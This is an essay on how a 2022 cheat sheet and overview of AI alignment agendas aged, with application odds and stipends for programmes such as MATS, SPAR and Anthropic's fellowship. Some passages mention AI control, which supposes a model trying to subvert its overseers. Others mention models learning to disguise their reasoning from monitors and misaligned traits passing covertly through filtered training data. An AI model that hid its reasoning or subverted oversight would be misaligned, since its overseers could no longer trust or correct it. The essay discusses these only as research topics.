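A LessWrong moderator wanted to curate the overview (recommend it to the whole site) but held off while corrections were still coming in. The site curated it on 13 September 2022, a week before the cheat sheet appeared, and praised roundups for letting more people find out with little effort what was going on in the field. A reader who was fairly new to AI safety estimated that compiling the same information on their own would have taken weeks.

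The overview was long enough that people still made their own short versions, which introduced new errors. On 25 January, a reading group held an event named after it, *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, but limited the discussion to the "four biggest players", Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, because there was so much to get through. A week later, a second event with the same title covered CHAI, the Center for AI Safety, Bowman and MIRI, bringing the total to eight of the overview's 24 approaches. The organisers introduced the second four as academic labs, but Larsen and Lifland describe only CHAI and Bowman's group that way.

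LessWrong's users also vote each year on the best posts of an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 reached the final vote, and a post needed at least one written review to qualify. In January 2024, the overview's reviewer called it well executed and said that people often linked to it, especially to help newcomers find their way around the field.

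Larsen and Lifland's overview is out of date. They last revised it on 9 October 2022, six weeks after publication. They had not promised further updates and had said others were welcome to write later versions. In March 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, listed both the overview and the cheat sheet among static resources "capturing a point in time", separately from websites that their owners kept updating. One reader of the overview proposed moving the text to GitHub, a site for shared projects, where contributors could add the best arguments for and against each approach. Another had saved the post to come back to but worried that it was no longer accurate, and a third asked for an update when it was almost two years old. Larsen and Lifland did not publish one, but other people have since published newer surveys.

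## Whether such a list can tell a newcomer where to apply

Wasil never offered the cheat sheet as a guide to applications, but a newcomer could easily use it as one, since it puts most of the field's well-known groups on a single page. That use depends on four premises:

1. The lines are accurate.
2. They are still true when the reader applies.
3. What a group works on is a good guide to where to apply.
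4. The reader can find out elsewhere whether the group has a place for them.

The premise that the cheat sheet is accurate mostly holds, though a few lines, such as the one on Redwood, put the emphasis in the wrong place. The other premises need more examination.

### How quickly the lines went out of date

Tamera Lanham's entry was out of date almost at once because she had recently joined Anthropic. Wasil kept listing her separately even after he revised Anthropic's entry. A reader who liked her idea of having models reason in writing should therefore have applied to Anthropic, but Anthropic's entry doesn't mention the idea. Wasil was more careful with Garrabrant and Demski, warning that the work he cited was years old.

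Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025 and shows what had happened to several other entries three years later.

| Entry | Wasil's line in 2022 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamera Lanham | Reading models' written reasoning | A field of its own, with 10 to 100 FTEs |
| Evan Hubinger | Detecting deceptive models, with MIRI funding | Leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment |
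| ARC | An honest "reporter" for an AGI's thoughts | 20 to 40 FTEs across the field work on extracting latent knowledge |
| OpenAI | A three-step plan, ending in AI that helps with alignment research | No public alignment agenda |
| DeepMind | No unified agenda | A published approach to AGI safety, with Rohin Shah as first author |
| Redwood | Engineers for ARC, adversarial training, interpretability | AI control |
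| Conjecture | Six aims, including simulacra theory | "Cognitive software", with no public safety research that year |

Of these cases, OpenAI's is the closest to a closure. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to pursue much the same plan that Wasil's line describes, and it disbanded the team the following year. Arb Research found several safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment. Jan Leike, who directed OpenAI's alignment work in 2022, now leads a team at Anthropic. Someone drawn to the plan in OpenAI's entry might have done better to follow Leike to Anthropic than to apply to OpenAI.

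Redwood still exists but now works on AI control, which assumes that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers and looks for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. MIRI has moved into technical governance. An applicant who relied on the cheat sheet's description of either organization would have an outdated idea of its work.

Lanham's agenda remained active after her entry went out of date. Arb Research lists 17 publications in one year on monitoring models' written reasoning, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The method works only if the writing reflects how the model reached its answer, and researchers worry that training could teach models to disguise their reasoning. This worry also applies to the second half of Lanham's entry, which proposed eliminating models whose reasoning was harmful, because repeatedly selecting models by what they write could favour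 those that hide such reasoning.

The best defence of the cheat sheet is that a reader who applied that autumn needed its descriptions to stay accurate for only a few months, and most of them probably did. The names lasted longer than the descriptions, and at least seven of the nine organisations were still active three years later. The theorists' agendas changed least. Wentworth's natural abstractions and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda still have their own entries in the 2025 review. SERI MATS, now called MATS, had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022, and its *Summer 2026* programme was planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The list is therefore still useful as a set of names to look up, but a reader who found it through the introductory thread of February 2025 was reading descriptions more than two years old, with nothing to show which were out of date.

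### Whether the research topic should decide

An analysis by MATS (2026) of five cohorts of applications provides some evidence that research groups working on different topics want different applicants. In the summer 2026 cohort, interpretability groups put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill, while groups working on control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills.

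Relevant experience also counted. For applicants to empirical research, half of the score that decided who went forward came from research skills, and MATS multiplied that half by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.6 depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the groups they had chosen. A distant background could therefore cost someone up to a fifth of the maximum total:

0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20.

Knowing what a group does can help an applicant avoid that loss, but it is less useful for deciding which group matters most. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a research lead at Timaeus describes spending a long time on that question and coming to think it was the wrong one. Most research areas have sensible people who can explain why the work is good, and others who can explain why it is bad. A newcomer can't settle these disputes in a few months, and the post calls personal fit far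 more important for a first job. It also recommends picking a small open problem that matches a group's interests, working on it, and then writing to the group for feedback. The cheat sheet suits that approach fairly well, because most of its research entries link to something the person or group has written.

An employer's name is an even weaker guide than its research topic. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research placement, had five tracks by September 2026: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. A reader who chose Anthropic from a list of alignment groups could end up working on something other than alignment.

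Even the safety projects would have been hard to predict from Wasil's line about interpretability and larger models. In one project Anthropic describes, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student this way, even after the data was rigorously filtered, but only when both models came from the same base model.

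Wasil's preference for popular groups causes another problem for applicants, because those groups attract the most competition. At SPAR, which matches applicants to mentored research projects, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR tells applicants that fit with their skills and goals matters more than the mentor's profile.

Applicants who do choose by topic often end up in a group other than their first choice. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* follows the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026. Forty (37 percent) joined the group they had ranked first, and 61 percent joined one of their top three. Another 22 percent joined a group they had ranked fourth or lower. The remaining 17 percent joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking at all. A rough idea of several groups may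 therefore be more useful than a firm favourite, and a list of one-line descriptions can provide it.

### What the applicant still has to find out

Wasil doesn't say which groups had openings, what qualifications they wanted, who would supervise a recruit, where the work was, what it paid or how many people they turned away. The post's readers could learn of hiring at only one group, Anthropic, from a comment by one of its employees.

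Much of this is now easy to look up for the larger programmes. For its summer 2027 cohort, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, MATS lists a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, free housing and food, and help with travel and visas. Fellows in the 2026 cohort could work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their group, and each had a mentor and a research manager. MATS did not require machine learning experience, and said many successful fellows came from fields such as mathematics, physics and policy research.

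Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require a PhD, publications or machine learning experience either, but it requires strong Python. It pays $3,850 a week, according to Rumage's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). The MATS stipend works out to about $1,600 a week, though free housing makes up part of the difference.

The odds have changed more than anything else. SERI MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022, its first round of open applications. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026:

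| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular groups | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

About three-fifths of those who passed the first screen were eliminated before they could apply to a particular group. Their choice of mentor hardly mattered until then, so a better list of agendas would not have helped most of them. It could have saved time for those who got further. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an unsuccessful applicant to an earlier cohort, recorded 22 hours of work, 13 of them on applications to particular groups.

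Rejection is also weaker evidence than it seems that an applicant would have done badly. In the three cohorts that MATS checked, the measures it took from applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. The obvious response is to apply to several places. At SPAR, the acceptance rate was 13 percent for people who applied to one or two projects and 20 percent for those who applied to three to five. The second group may have been stronger applicants, but they also had more chances.

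The cheat sheet's one-line summaries can reasonably leave out salaries and other job details when an organisation has a careers page where readers can look them up. The omission matters more for the six entries about individuals, because a researcher with an interesting agenda may have no money, no vacancies and no wish to supervise anyone.

### An engineer and a mathematician in September 2022

Suppose two people read the cheat sheet on the day it came out. One is a software engineer who writes good Python but has never trained a model. The other has a doctorate in probability and rarely writes code.

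The engineer can easily draw up a shortlist of four possible employers and two courses. Redwood's entry mentions teams of engineers, Anthropic and OpenAI both build large models, and Encultured needs people to make a video game. MLAB's entry is about finding engineers for Redwood and similar organisations, and ML Safety Scholars would teach the machine learning the engineer lacks. The engineer still has to find out which of the four are hiring, whether they would take someone without machine learning experience, and when MLAB will next run.

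The mathematician would probably shortlist Kosoy, who is inventing a new branch of probability, then Garrabrant and Demski, Wentworth, and MIRI, which is the only organisation of the four. Neither Wentworth's line nor the two lines on SERI MATS includes the most useful fact for this reader, that he was a mentor there that summer. The programme was therefore a way to work with him, and it accepted about one applicant in three at the time. The mathematician might instead follow Wasil's closing suggestion to message him or apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which could pay for independent work but would not supply a supervisor.

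The mathematician's shortlist may also be too narrow. Going by the summer 2026 data, a strong mathematician should consider interpretability groups as well as theorists. In the cheat sheet, that means adding Anthropic, Redwood and Hubinger, which someone who rarely writes code might well have skipped. The odds of an offer were similar across the broad categories in 2026. MATS made offers to 6.4 percent of those who selected its empirical track and 5.2 percent of those who selected theory, though applicants could select both. The engineer shouldn't be put off by a lack of experience either. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by someone who applied with no machine learning on their résumé and got a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026.

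Both readers get something from the list. The engineer gets employers to contact, while the mathematician mostly gets things to read.

### What is known of its use

Evidence that people read the cheat sheet is easy to find. Besides the newcomers' guides and introductory threads, a weekly summary of forum posts linked to it eight days after publication. Someone linked to it that November in a thread for basic questions about AGI safety, and the first of Arb Research's annual reviews linked to it a year later.

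None of this shows that the cheat sheet changed where anyone applied. A link shows only that someone thought the post worth sharing, and the commenter who called the entries good starting points was talking about learning and discussion. Better evidence would be an applicant who named the post as the reason for choosing a group, or a programme that asked applicants how they had heard of it. The lack of such evidence doesn't prove much, since people rarely mention a four-minute read when they describe their careers. The Timaeus researcher says they found their job through LessWrong. They also used the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and thought that most public openings in AI safety appeared in one of those two places.

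### What a newcomer can use now

When the first of the annual reviews came out in November 2023, 14 months after the cheat sheet, its main author complained that existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old to guide anyone. He also wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

The 2025 edition is much bigger, with about 800 links. One of its stated aims is to help new researchers get oriented and find people to talk to. It has a section on the large companies, but it sorts most work by research agenda instead of employer. A typical entry gives the theory of change, some of the people involved, published criticisms, funders, an estimate of staff and a list of recent work. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, roughly eight times as long as Wasil spent. The edition also lists organisations that published nothing that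 year, and has a "graveyard" for inactive work. Sorting by agenda solves the problem with Lanham's entry, because an agenda can stay in the same place in the list when a researcher changes jobs.

The extra time did not prevent serious mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that pays for its own alignment research, reported that the three papers listed in its entry did not exist under those titles, although the links led to real work. The entry's one published criticism seemed not to exist, and its web address was plainly a placeholder. The commenter suspected a language model and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research has since corrected the titles and removed the criticism. When another reader asked how much AI had gone into the review, the reply was that its authors had written all of it themselves. In their notes on method, they say they used language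 models for tasks such as filtering links and extracting details, and watched the results closely. They evidently missed the errors in this entry, so an applicant should open a paper before mentioning it in a cover letter.

Arb Research doesn't list vacancies, so an applicant needs a second source for those, such as the Effective Altruism opportunities board. The board's entry for *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* gives the deadline, the location, the skills wanted and what happens if a fellow can't get a US visa. It has much less information about the research.

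*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how ready the applicant is. It puts MATS, the Anthropic fellowship and PIBBSS in its most competitive research group, and SPAR and the AI Safety Camp among those for people doing a first mentored project. The author admits that the placements are based partly on feel, but they might still stop a beginner from spending 22 hours on the wrong application. A commenter on the 2025 review listed eight ways to get involved that are "not bottlenecked on admissions", including volunteering with AI Safety Quest. Applications for the summer 2027 MATS cohort open on 17 December.
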